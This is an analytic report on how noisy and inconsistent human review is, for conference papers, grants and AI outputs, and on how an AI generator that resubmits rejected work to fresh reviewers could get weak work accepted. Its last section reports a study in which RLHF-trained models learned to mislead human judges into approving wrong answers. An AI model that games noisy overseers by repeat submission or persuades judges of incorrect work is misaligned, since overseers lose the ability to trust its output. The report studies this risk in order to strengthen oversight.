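In the 2021 data, one panel's recommendation for a talk was hardly better evidence that the other panel would accept the paper than a recommendation for a poster. Of the 54 recommendations for a talk, 26 were for papers that the other panel rejected outright. Papers that one panel picked for a talk therefore had a 52% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 49% for papers picked for a poster (own calculation).

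The panels also disagreed about another rare label, the flag for ethical review. One set of panels flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with three in common. An evaluator who accepts only outstanding work to make review more reliable may end up with a more arbitrary selection.

### An estimate from public reviews

Double review takes a lot of work. The 2021 experiment added about 10% to the workload of a programme committee of more than 9,000 people. Huang tried to get the same information from 134,912 reviews that ICLR had already published, covering 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025.

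The method has three steps. The first treats each score as a rounded version of a hidden opinion, which is the sum of the paper's quality and the reviewer's noise. Reviews of the same paper differ only through noise, so comparing the spread of scores within papers with the spread between papers gives the share of variation due to quality, which was between 38% and 58%, depending on the year. The second step uses papers with known outcomes to estimate how the average and spread of a paper's scores translate into a decision. The third simulates two new sets of scores for each paper, turns each set into a decision and counts how often the two decisions differ. They differed for 20% to 25% of papers with the number of reviewers that ICLR typically used each year.

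Huang then compared the simulation for 2021 with that year's NeurIPS experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers and matching the acceptance rate. The real panels disagreed on 26.6% of papers. Simulated panels of three reviewers disagreed on 24.0%, which is within the margin of error, but simulated panels of four disagreed on 21.9%, which is outside it. Panels at NeurIPS 2021 probably usually had four reviewers, so the method appears to overstate how consistent reviewing is.

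This is the same error as in the 2014 model, and Huang suspects the same cause, because the published scores were recorded after the reviewers' discussion. A simpler possible cause is that the simulation applies a fixed rule to the scores, while area chairs also use their own judgment. When Huang added randomness to the decision stage, disagreement among panels of four rose to 25.7%, enough to close the gap without assuming any effect of discussion.

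The comparison rules out very consistent reviewers better than very noisy ones. When Huang set the share of quality at 70%, simulated disagreement fell to 11.5%, far below the real figure. Setting the share at 20%, about half the model's estimate for 2021, gave 25.6% disagreement, which fits the experiment well. The true noise could therefore be much larger than the estimate.

Review does not appear to have become more random as conferences have grown, though researchers often complain that it has. NeurIPS submissions increased more than fivefold between the two experiments with no visible change in consistency. ICLR grew about 24-fold between 2017 and 2025, and Huang finds no clear trend there either. For simulated panels of two, disagreement does rise by 0.62 percentage points a year. But withdrawals before a decision also rose, from none on record in 2017 to 25% in 2025, and these were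 mostly weak papers on which any two panels would have agreed. When the simulation includes them, the rise in disagreement shrinks to 0.21 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The typical number of reviewers also rose from three to four in 2021, which made decisions steadier. Using the actual number of reviewers, disagreement rose by 0.25 points a year, which was again not significant. Nine yearly figures are too few to detect a small trend, and ICLR changed its rating scale several times over that period. Huang also wrote the analysis plan after starting to fit the models, so the results are exploratory.

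### Grant applications

Reviewers agreed even less on applications for research funding. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) re-enacted the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) because they could not access its real review records. They gave 25 real applications to 43 reviewers. The estimated reliability, meaning the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same application, was zero, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed.

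According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent in how they turned the weaknesses they had listed into a score, but reviewers differed from one another in how they did this. An applicant would therefore gain more from a new reviewer than from asking the same one again.

The same team found that after discussion, reviewers within a panel largely agreed, but different panels agreed no more than chance would predict. The slides *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels. A panel's verdict would therefore have looked fairly reliable to anyone who saw only that panel.

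However, the zero came from 25 applications that NIH had already funded, so they were all good. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) show in *When zero may not be zero* that reliability falls when the works under review are similar in quality, as several drafts of one paper are. With few reviewers per application, the estimate can also be exactly zero when the true reliability is higher. They analysed 2,076 NIH applications and 72 from another American review body, ranging from poor to excellent, and found reliabilities above 0.6 in both sets. The 2018 study therefore shows that reviewers struggle to rank applications that are all good, not that grant review is arbitrary. The NeurIPS panels had similar trouble agreeing on which papers should get talks.

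In a much larger study, ordinary grant review fell between these results. For *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reliability was between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review and between 0.50 and 0.65 for an application's average score. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take eight reviewers per application at the Norwegian Cancer Society and 14 at the Foundation Dam. Replacing a few erratic reviewers would not help much, because stable differences between reviewers explained only 3% of the variation in how far scores strayed from an application's average. Most of the rest came from the application or had no identifiable source.

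### Consistent panels can be wrong

All these studies measure whether evaluators agree, but evaluators can agree because they make the same mistake. In the Norwegian data, outside experts whom funders chose for their subject knowledge disagreed about 15% more than average. This is probably not a reason to use less knowledgeable evaluators, since experts may notice different problems or hold firmer views about open questions in their field.

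Cortes and Lawrence tested reviewers' judgments against citations, a measure of quality that does not come from reviewers. Seven years after the 2014 conference, they compared its papers' citation counts, on a logarithmic scale, with the original review scores. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.051 with a standard error of 0.049, so review scores barely predicted later influence. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, 427 of which had appeared in other journals or conferences. Here the correlation was 0.22, small but clearly above zero. The most cited of the rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

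Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the conference was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The first claim is overstated, since the correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers accounts for only about 5% of the variation in citations. The second needs the same caution as the grant study, because accepted papers have a narrow range of high scores, which weakens any correlation among them. If scores predicted citations equally well at every level, and the conference had accepted the top quarter by score, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply one of about 0.15 among accepted papers (own calculation, assuming bell curves). The observed 0.051 is about two standard errors below that. The narrow range therefore explains part of the weak result, and reviewers may also be worse at telling good papers apart.

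Citations are an imperfect measure of quality because they reward fashionable topics and useful tools, and reviewers weren't asked to predict them when scoring quality. A separate score for likely impact correlated slightly better with citations, at 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing explains this, since a clear paper makes reviewers surer of themselves and is easier for others to build on. The two panels' confidence in their reviews of the same paper also correlated, at 0.39. If clear writing makes most reviewers more confident, it could also become a shared bias, because a well-written paper with a hidden error would reassure one panel after another.

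Cortes and Lawrence see some value in inconsistency. Panels will make mistakes, and it may be better if they make different ones, because a shared mistake would shut out the same kind of paper every time. An unusual but good paper that half of all panels misjudge will probably get in within two or three attempts.

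## An estimate of acceptance after many attempts

In the 2021 experiment, a single NeurIPS panel accepted 22.7% of papers on average, and at least one of two panels accepted 34.2%. Nobody has sent the same papers to ten panels, so estimating what would happen requires a model of how the chance of acceptance varies from paper to paper. Two different models fitted to the 2021 counts agree closely for up to ten attempts. Both assume that every attempt goes to a new panel of the same kind, with the same standard for acceptance and no knowledge of earlier verdicts. All figures without a named source are this report's own calculations.

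### Two models fitted to the same counts

Let p be a paper's chance of acceptance by a randomly chosen panel. The average of p is the acceptance rate, 401/1,764 = 0.2273. The average of p² is the chance that two panels both accept a paper, 99/882 = 0.1122. The share of papers accepted at least once in two attempts is therefore 2 × 0.2273 − 0.1122 = 0.3424.

The beta distribution is a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). A paper that one panel has accepted has a chance of (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) with the next panel, which in 2021 was 0.1122/0.2273 = 0.4938. Solving the two equations gives

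α + β = (1 − 0.4938)/(0.4938 − 0.2273) = 1.90

α = 0.2273 × 1.90 = 0.43 and β = 1.90 − 0.43 = 1.47

With α below 1, the curve is highest near zero, so many papers have almost no chance with any panel. After k rejections, the chance of another rejection is (β + k)/(α + β + k). The chance of five rejections in a row is therefore 0.773 × 0.851 × 0.889 × 0.912 × 0.927 = 0.494, so 51% of papers are accepted within five attempts. Continuing the product gives 62% within ten and 71% within twenty. If every paper had the same 22.7% chance each time, 92% would be accepted within ten attempts. The 62% figure is lower because the papers still being resubmitted are increasingly weak, so their average chance falls from 22.7% on the first attempt to 14.9% on the second, 7.3% on the fifth and 4.0% on the tenth.

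The normal model starts from quality and noise instead. Quality q follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a panel's score is

score = √r × q + √(1 − r) × noise

where r is the panel correlation and the noise follows the same bell curve. The bar is 0.748, because 22.7% of a bell curve lies above that point. The two panels' scores must both clear the bar 11.2% of the time, and this happens when r is about 0.56. That is slightly below the correlation of 0.586 between the real panels' scores, but inside the 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.63 that Huang calculates for it. Since √0.56 = 0.748 and √0.44 = 0.663, the chance of acceptance for a paper of quality q is

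p(q) = Φ((0.748q − 0.748)/0.663)

where Φ again gives the share of a bell curve below a point. The two 0.748s are equal by coincidence: one is the weight on quality and the other is the bar. A paper one standard deviation above average therefore has an even chance each time. The share of all papers that get in within n attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p(q))ⁿ over the bell curve of quality.

The normal model can also estimate false acceptances. Here, the 22.7% of papers with the highest quality (q above 0.748) deserve a place, and accepting any other paper is a false acceptance.

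| Attempts allowed | Accepted, beta model | Accepted, normal model | Share of accepted papers from outside the true top 22.7% | Chance that a paper from outside the top 22.7% gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 34% | 34% | 45% | 20% |
| 5 | 51% | 51% | 56% | 37% |
| 10 | 62% | 62% | 64% | 51% |
| 20 | 71% | 72% | 69% | 64% |
| 50 | 80% | 82% | 72% | 77% |
| No review | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

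Precision falls from 62% with one attempt to 44% when up to five are allowed and 36% when up to ten are. Accepting everything would give 23%, so allowing ten attempts removes about two thirds of the advantage that a single round of review has over no review.

The first few retries correct many wrong rejections. Of the papers that belong in the top group, 62% are accepted on the first attempt, 83% within two attempts, and 98% within five. Hardly any good papers are left after that. False acceptances make up 59% of the papers first accepted on the second attempt and 96% of those first accepted on attempts six to ten. A limit of two or three attempts would keep most of the benefit to good papers rejected by chance.

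Most false acceptances are near misses, as the earlier mathematics suggests, but the bottom half's share of accepted papers also rises, from 9% on one attempt to 17% within five and 24% within ten. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* finds a similar share for one attempt, about one in ten, using its own model of the same experiments with a slightly higher acceptance rate.

### What happens to a single paper

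How much resubmission helps depends on a paper's quality, which an average over all papers obscures. In the normal model, a median paper has a 13% chance of acceptance on its first attempt, 50% within five attempts and 75% within ten. A paper at the 25th percentile of quality has a 3% chance on its first attempt, 26% within ten and 78% within fifty.

| Paper is better than | First attempt | Within 5 | Within 10 | Within 50 | Average attempts needed | Expert hours |
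|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of papers | 62% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 1.6 | 10 |
| 75% | 36% | 89% | 99% | over 99% | 2.8 | 17 |
| 50% | 13% | 50% | 75% | over 99% | 7.7 | 46 |
| 25% | 3% | 14% | 26% | 78% | 34 | about 200 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 22% | 199 | about 1,200 |

If a generator keeps submitting until acceptance, the average number of attempts is 1 divided by the chance of acceptance on each attempt. The last column multiplies that average by six expert hours per submission. *Change the Funnel* reaches this figure by counting three full reviews and assuming that a review done properly takes two hours. The figure excludes area chairs' time.

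Human authors probably do not plan for this many attempts. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, the median NeurIPS 2021 author put their paper's chance of acceptance at about 70%, nearly three times the actual rate. At 70%, a paper would need 1.4 attempts on average. Conference review is also slow. The 2021 round took four months from the submission deadline to the decisions, so 7.7 rounds would take about two and a half years, compared with little more than a week for an evaluator who answers within a day.

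### Who pays for the attempts

Evaluators spend about 46 expert hours on a median paper before one panel accepts it. The resources the generator needs depend mainly on how good the paper has to be.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports the lowest cost, $10 to $15 per paper, for a version of the automated research system The AI Scientist that works from human-written templates. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chose its own topics and produced 166 papers in 417 hours for about $186,000, or $1,120 each. At the high end, *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports an average cost of $3,765 per paper, including computing, with each paper taking two to three days. Nine experienced reviewers compared 33 of its papers with accepted human ones and rated the two groups equal overall.

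If that rating is right, the expensive system's papers would need few attempts. The average accepted paper in the normal model has a quality of 0.99, which gives it a 50% chance of acceptance with each new panel. It needs two attempts on average, which take 12 hours of expert time. Generating such a paper may well cost more than reviewing it.

The imbalance appears when the generator retries. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes an AI system that revises an existing paper through five rounds of AI review, including new experiments, for about $65. Evaluating the resubmission takes another six hours of expert time. A retry therefore costs the generator less than the evaluators unless an expert's hour is worth less than $11, and resubmitting the paper unchanged costs the generator even less.

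If a generator's papers vary in quality as NeurIPS submissions do, and a new paper costs $3,765 and a retry $65, then submitting each paper once costs $3,765/0.2273, or about $16,600, per acceptance and uses 26 expert hours. In the beta model, the generator spends the least per acceptance by submitting each paper up to about 38 times before writing a new one. By then the chance that the next attempt is accepted has fallen to 0.43/38.9, or 1.1%, so a further acceptance by retrying would cost as much as one from a new paper. This policy cuts the generator's cost per acceptance by almost two thirds, to about $5,900, but quadruples the expert time to about 105 hours.

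This calculation ignores delay, which would rule out 38 rounds at a conference. It also assumes that revision does not improve the paper. If each revision instead raised the quality of a median paper by a quarter of a standard deviation, its chance of acceptance within five attempts would be 85%, compared with 50% for an unchanged paper. From the fourth version on, it would belong in the top 22.7%, so accepting it would be correct. The concern is a generator that resubmits only to obtain another verdict, without using the rejections to fix the work.

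Generators that produce weaker papers impose a larger review burden even without resubmitting. Of the 95 papers that at least two reviewers rated for Tang and colleagues, only two had an average rating at the acceptance threshold. At that rate, if every paper were submitted once, each acceptance would cost about $53,000 and take about 285 hours of expert time. Two papers are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the example shows that a poor generator can take up a lot of reviewers' time even when review works well.

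### How the results change with the assumptions

The table compares the normal model with several variations. Each keeps the single-attempt acceptance rate at 22.7% and allows up to ten attempts. In the last two rows, every generator resubmits until its work is accepted or it has used all ten attempts.

| Assumption | Accepted within 10 attempts | False acceptances, one attempt | False acceptances, ten attempts |
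|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, panel correlation 0.56 | 62% | 38% | 64% |
| Panel correlation 0.4 | 71% | 46% | 68% |
| Panel correlation 0.7 | 54% | 30% | 58% |
| Half of the noise repeats on every attempt | 49% | 38% | 56% |
| A quarter of measured quality is shared bias | 62% | 45% | 65% |
| Fixed number of places | 23% | 38% | 26% |
| Fixed share of submissions accepted | 84% | 38% | 73% |

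#### More or less agreement between panels

The correlations of 0.4 and 0.7 both fall slightly outside the range consistent with the 2021 decisions. At 0.4, one panel would accept 41% of the papers that another accepted, and at 0.7 it would accept 59%. The observed figure was 49%, and Huang's 95% interval is 43% to 55%. Testing 0.7 is still worthwhile because Huang's simulated panels of four reached 0.67.

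Even with a correlation of 0.7, more than half of all papers are accepted within ten attempts, and most of those are false acceptances. More consistent panels mainly help keep out weak papers. A median paper's chance on the first attempt falls from 13% to 9%, and the average number of attempts it needs rises from 7.7 to 11.6. It needs only six attempts on average with a correlation of 0.4. The share of papers accepted within ten attempts falls from 64% to 58% across Huang's narrower interval for the correlation between scores, 0.54 to 0.63.

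#### Errors that are partly shared

If half of the noise variance repeats on every attempt, as it might when the same reviewers judge the paper each time, 49% of papers get in within ten attempts, compared with 62% when each panel is new. Within two attempts, 31% get in. This is lower than the 34% in the 2021 experiment, as expected, because that experiment used separate panels.

The model treats bias that all panels share as part of a paper's quality. Suppose this bias makes up a quarter of the variance in measured quality, perhaps because all panels favor polished writing. Panels still agree as often as before, so the acceptance figures stay the same. Measured against the papers' true quality, false acceptances rise from 38% to 45% on the first attempt, but only from 64% to 65% within ten attempts, because by then so many papers have been accepted that the bias makes little difference.

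*Change the Funnel* tested a larger bias by adding a presentation effect with half as much variance as quality. Simulated panels then agreed on 56% of acceptances, up from 50%, but accepted only 66% of the papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, down from 75%.

#### A fixed number of places

The main estimate assumes a fixed acceptance bar, however many papers clear it. This assumption suits a person approving code changes, who can accept any number of them. A conference may have limited places, in which case the bar must rise as resubmissions increase.

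Suppose the number of new papers stays the same each year and the conference has places for 22.7% of them. If everyone resubmits up to ten times, the bar rises from 0.748 to about 1.65, and each round accepts 2.6% of the papers submitted. False acceptances fall to 26%, fewer than with one attempt each. This fits the earlier result that a strict bar and many attempts select well if noise follows a bell curve. Occasional lapses by reviewers would reduce or even remove the improvement.

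It would also take more expert time, because each paper would need 8.7 attempts on average and use 52 expert hours instead of six. And it depends on everyone being equally persistent. If half of the papers get ten attempts and the other half get one, each paper in the first group has a 36% chance of acceptance and each paper in the second has a 9% chance, although the two groups are equally good. A fixed number of places protects the conference from being flooded with accepted papers, but honest authors who give up after one rejection lose places to a generator that keeps resubmitting.

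NeurIPS has followed neither rule. It accepted 25.6% of 9,122 submissions in 2021, and *Change the Funnel* reports that it accepted 25.7% of 30,709 in 2026, so the number of places has grown with the number of submissions. This is the worst of the three rules if the extra submissions are resubmissions, because they increase the number of places and are weaker than new papers. If everyone resubmitted up to ten times and the conference still accepted 22.7% of submissions in each round, the bar would have to fall to about 0.19. Eventually 84% of all papers would be accepted, and 73% of those would be false acceptances, close to the 77% with no review. Growth from new papers would not have this effect, and this estimate does not cover how much of the real growth came from resubmissions.

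#### From two panels to ten

The extrapolation is the least certain step. Two panels per paper give only the average of p and the average of p², and very different distributions of p can have the same two averages.

At one extreme, 54% of papers have no chance of acceptance and the rest have a 49% chance on each attempt. This fits the two-panel counts exactly. Nearly every paper that can get in does so within five attempts, and the total never passes 46%. At the other extreme, 9% of papers are certain to get in and the rest have a 14.9% chance on each attempt. This also fits the counts, but 60% of papers get in within five attempts, 82% within ten and 96% within twenty. Every other distribution of chances that fits the counts gives a result between these two, so based on the counts alone, the share accepted within ten attempts could be anywhere from 46% to 82%.

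Both extremes are implausible because they sort papers into two groups, while real review scores vary gradually. The beta and normal models allow for gradual variation and give almost the same answer at ten attempts. But both assume a smooth curve, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A large group of hopeless papers, such as papers on the wrong subject, would put the real figure below 62%.

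The later publication of rejected papers gives a rough check on the beta model. Cortes and Lawrence traced 34% of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to other journals and conferences. The most common destination, with 72 papers, was AAAI, another large AI conference, whose deadline fell six days after the NeurIPS decisions. Only 15 of the papers appeared at a later NeurIPS. In the model, 31% of rejected papers get in within three further attempts at venues as strict as NeurIPS, and 36% within four, so the observed 34% falls between the two. Nobody knows how many attempts the authors made, and some of the venues were easier to get into, so this comparison shows only that the model's estimates for repeated attempts are not unreasonable.

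The estimate also depends somewhat on the data. The main estimate counts papers that authors withdrew in 2021 as rejected by both panels. Without those papers, the beta model gives a 58% chance of acceptance within five attempts and 70% within ten. The 2014 counts give 57% and 68%, but they cover only 166 papers. Both sets have a higher acceptance rate for a single attempt, about 26%, which explains part of the difference. For a generator that never withdraws anything, including the withdrawn papers is probably more accurate.

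A better experiment would need fewer panel verdicts than the 1,764 that the 2021 organisers collected. Sending 100 randomly chosen papers to ten panels each would take 1,000 verdicts and measure the share of papers accepted within ten attempts to within about ten percentage points. That would be enough to distinguish the smooth models' prediction of 62% from either 46% or 82%. Sending all 882 papers to a third panel would be much less informative, because the two extremes and the beta model predict similar totals after three attempts, at 40%, 44% and 42%.

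## How consistently people judge the work of AI systems

The estimate of 62% acceptance within ten attempts is based on how panels judged research papers. People who oversee AI systems mostly judge other work, such as reports, medical answers and code, often alone. In recent measurements, two experts who judged such work separately agreed about as closely as two NeurIPS panels did on papers. Online raters choosing between chatbot answers agreed much less.

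### Agreement rates on four tasks

The slowest of these judgments, at over an hour each, were in *GDPval* (2025), for which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI gathered 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Three experienced members of the relevant occupation compared each AI deliverable with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Two graders agreed 70.8% of the time, counting half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner.

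In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects. Three evaluators each decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's, and they agreed 94.4% of the time. When evaluators had to say which of two AI deliverables was closer to success, or call them equal, agreement fell to 56.9%. Evaluators gave opposite answers in only 5.9% of those comparisons.

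In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 grades from 186 physicians who judged AI answers to health questions for the HealthBench benchmark. Each grade was a yes or no on whether an answer met one criterion. Usually two physicians graded each of the 29,511 cases, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them. Physicians who graded answers to 250 Chinese cases for *ClinConsensus* (2026) also agreed on some answers more than others. The hardest answers to judge were often plausible overall but left out something important, such as when to seek emergency care.

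People who rate chatbot answers for training usually compare two and choose the better one. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 online workers make 20 such choices each, using pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time. The dataset's own researchers had agreed with its raters 63% of the time.

Consistency is hardest to assess for code, because only one maintainer judged each patch in METR's study. Four maintainers from three projects judged 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. METR could only measure how often a maintainer's new verdict matched the project's earlier one. Maintainers approved 68% of the merged patches, but with so few patches, the true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80% (own calculation). Many of the rejections were mild. On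 average, maintainers rated the merged patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable. The projects' standards may also have changed since they merged those patches.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives one directly comparable figure for research papers. In reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, two reviewers' scores favoured the same paper out of two 61.0% of the time. The last two columns of the table are this report's own calculations, explained below.

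| Task | Judges | Items | Agreement | Expected by chance | Correlation between two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or human deliverable better (GDPval) | Occupational experts | 220 tasks | 70.8% | At least 50% | At most 0.61 |
| Accept freelance project (Remote Labor Index) | Trained evaluators | 240 projects | 94.4% | 91–93% | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Medical answer meets criterion (HealthBench) | 186 physicians | 29,511 cases | 77.5% | 65% | 0.58 |
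| Better chatbot answer, new raters against old labels | 50 online workers | About 1,000 choices | 56.1% | 50% | 0.19 |
| Better chatbot answer, researchers against original raters | Dataset's creators and raters | HH-RLHF pairs | 63% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Approve an already merged patch (METR) | 4 maintainers | 47 patches | 68% | About 44% | Cannot be estimated |
| Better of two conference papers | Conference reviewers | 26,731 papers | 61.0% | 50% | 0.34 |

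The chance figure for patches assumes that maintainers approve at random, at their overall rate for patches that pass the automated tests. METR's averages imply that they approved about 40% of the AI-written patches that passed.

### Why the raw rates cannot be compared

The freelance evaluators have the highest agreement rate in the table but may not be the most consistent judges. The best agent completed only 2.5% of projects, so chance inflates the evaluators' agreement rate even more than it did for the NeurIPS panels.

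How often a second evaluator confirms an acceptance matters more for repeated submission. The six agents' average success rate, decided by majority vote, was 1.75%. Given 94.4% agreement between pairs of evaluators, this implies that a second evaluator would confirm 17% to 38% of the first one's acceptances (own calculation). Mazeika and colleagues knew that false acceptances could distort such low success rates, so they audited every deliverable that evaluators had marked as successful.

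They also expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex. Agents have since improved a great deal, and Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude Fable 5.2 model completed 41.3% of the projects. At that rate, chance agreement is only 52%, so we can't infer from the earlier 94.4% how consistently people would judge current agents. Patwardhan and colleagues similarly found that graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's.

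The normal model fitted to papers can put these tasks on one scale. The pass rate determines the bar for passing, and the agreement rate determines the correlation between two judges' impressions of the work. HealthBench physicians passed 77% of cases, which puts the bar 0.74 standard deviations below the average impression. Two physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so both passed 65.75% and both failed 11.75%. In the model, these rates correspond to a correlation of 0.58 between their impressions.

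For a choice between two options that are equally likely to win, the same model gives a simple formula:

r = sin(π × (A − ½))

where A is the agreement rate. For GDPval, this gives sin(0.208π), or 0.61. That is an upper limit, because ties and lopsided contests both raise the agreement that chance would produce.

The NeurIPS experiments provide a check on the formula, which gives a correlation of 0.34 between two individual conference reviewers. Averaging three independent reviewers' scores would raise the correlation to 0.61, close to the 0.55 and 0.59 measured between real panels. A single occupational expert may therefore be as consistent as a conference panel, though an expert who spends an hour on one comparison is probably more careful than most overseers.

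The physicians' correlation of 0.58 calls for more caution because some HealthBench criteria are much easier to meet than others, which alone produces a lot of agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 15.8% of the variation in grades to the criterion. Without that variation, the correlation drops to roughly 0.4 (own calculation). A generator that resubmits an answer is graded on the same criteria each time, so the lower figure is closer to the consistency it would encounter.

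Differences in severity between physicians explain only 2.4% of the variation, so a generator would gain little by looking for a lenient one. Most of the remaining variation is specific to the case. The odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded as when it involved no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty did not affect the odds.

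### Ten attempts with a lenient judge

Two physicians agree about as well as two NeurIPS panels, but repeated submission would work much better on the physicians because they pass 77% of answers, while the panels accepted 23% of papers. If the worst 23% of medical answers deserve to fail and the correlation is 0.58, one of those answers has a 37% chance of passing with one physician and a 92% chance of passing with at least one of ten. For a paper outside the top 22.7%, the fitted model gave an 11% chance of acceptance by one panel and a 51% chance of acceptance by at least one of ten. GDPval's experts fall in between. If half of the deliverables deserve to pass and the correlation is 0.61, a deliverable from the worse half has a 21% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 74% chance of passing within ten (own calculations).

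An estimate based on conference papers can badly understate the danger in settings where judging is more lenient, even if the judges are equally noisy. Much everyday oversight is lenient because most of what an assistant produces is acceptable and the overseer is looking for exceptions.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that an expert can save time and money by asking a model for a deliverable, reviewing it, asking again if it is unsatisfactory, and doing the job unaided if no version is good enough. But as the earlier mathematics showed, late acceptances are more likely to be mistakes.

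If a patch that deserves merging has a 68% chance of approval in each review, a second independent review would raise its chance of being approved at least once to 90% (own calculation). METR's data don't include a matching figure for bad patches, because nobody sent a rejected patch to a second maintainer. The two scikit-learn maintainers could have reviewed the same patches, but METR split the patches between them.

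### Asking the same person again

A lone overseer is less vulnerable to resubmission if they judge the same work the same way each time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who had compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions judged 75 of the pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the pairs, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

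This is more consistent than it looks, because participants could also call a tie. They did so in 18% of judgments across the study, so a random second verdict would have matched the first only 41% of the time. If ties were equally common in the repeats, the correlation between a person's two impressions was about 0.66. For two different people judging chatbot answers, the correlation was 0.19 to 0.40 (see table). The gap between these figures reflects personal taste that persists from day to day, which makes up 43% to 58% of the noise (own calculations).

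The earlier estimate for papers included a case in which half of the noise repeats on every attempt, which these ratings suggest is about right for a single overseer. If half of a physician's noise also repeats, a bad medical answer has about a 76% chance of passing within ten attempts with one physician, compared with 92% with ten different physicians (own calculation). Keeping the same overseer helps, but repeated attempts can still easily get bad work past a lenient one. These conclusions rest on only 75 repeated judgments from ten people, and the comparison uses different raters and different answers.

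Two other annotation projects found similar results. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI answers were. Their scores were stable when they saw a pair again after a long delay with the order reversed, but different raters agreed only modestly. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Each rater seems to have had a settled but different idea of what "similar" meant. Sorting news articles by topic depends less on taste, and one person who repeated that task for *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) reached about 0.80 against their own earlier labels.

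Judges might also resist resubmission by remembering what they rejected, but another part of Wu's experiment suggests that such memory is unreliable. In four of each participant's 20 comparisons, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One praised the accuracy of a rejected answer that described Lucifer as a planet. The participants were online workers reading unfamiliar text with little at stake, and they could no longer see the two answers side by side. A maintainer who has written a detailed rejection would probably remember it better.

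Maintainers in the METR study saw several different patches for the same issue, one per round of review. They did not become clearly stricter or more lenient. The chance of approval rose by 1.6 percentage points per round, with a margin of error from a 6-point fall to a 9-point rise. This differs from the Anthropic test in which people approved more dangerous commands as a session went on. However, the maintainers did not know who had written each patch, so they had no reason to suspect that anyone was trying repeatedly.

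### What judges get wrong together

The correlations above count any mistake that judges share as part of quality. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked computer science and engineering students whether AI-written programs were correct. The students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only at 0.49 with actual correctness. If correctness were the only thing their verdicts had in common, they would have correlated with one another at just 0.49², or 0.24. About three fifths of the students' agreement therefore came from something other than correctness (own calculation).

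Not all of that was error, because a program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Students would also agree with one another if they were more willing to approve a program with one small bug than a badly broken one. Still, the share is well above the quarter assumed for shared bias in the earlier estimate.

The experiment mainly tested what happens when training rewards a model for human approval. This is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a scorer learns to imitate human ratings and the model then learns to produce what the scorer rates highly. Wen and colleagues used two small models with about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

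For the reading task, the researchers tried one scorer trained on judgments of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For programming, they noticed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so their scorer rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. This crude rule predicted the students' verdicts almost as well as another student did, with a correlation of 0.59.

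35 experienced readers and 10 students judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They approved the answers from after training 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although correctness had barely improved. The wrong-answer figures in the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

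| Task and scorer | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Approved at least once in two independent attempts, before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, scorer trained on similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 65% |
| Reading, scorer trained on chatbot votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% | 72% |
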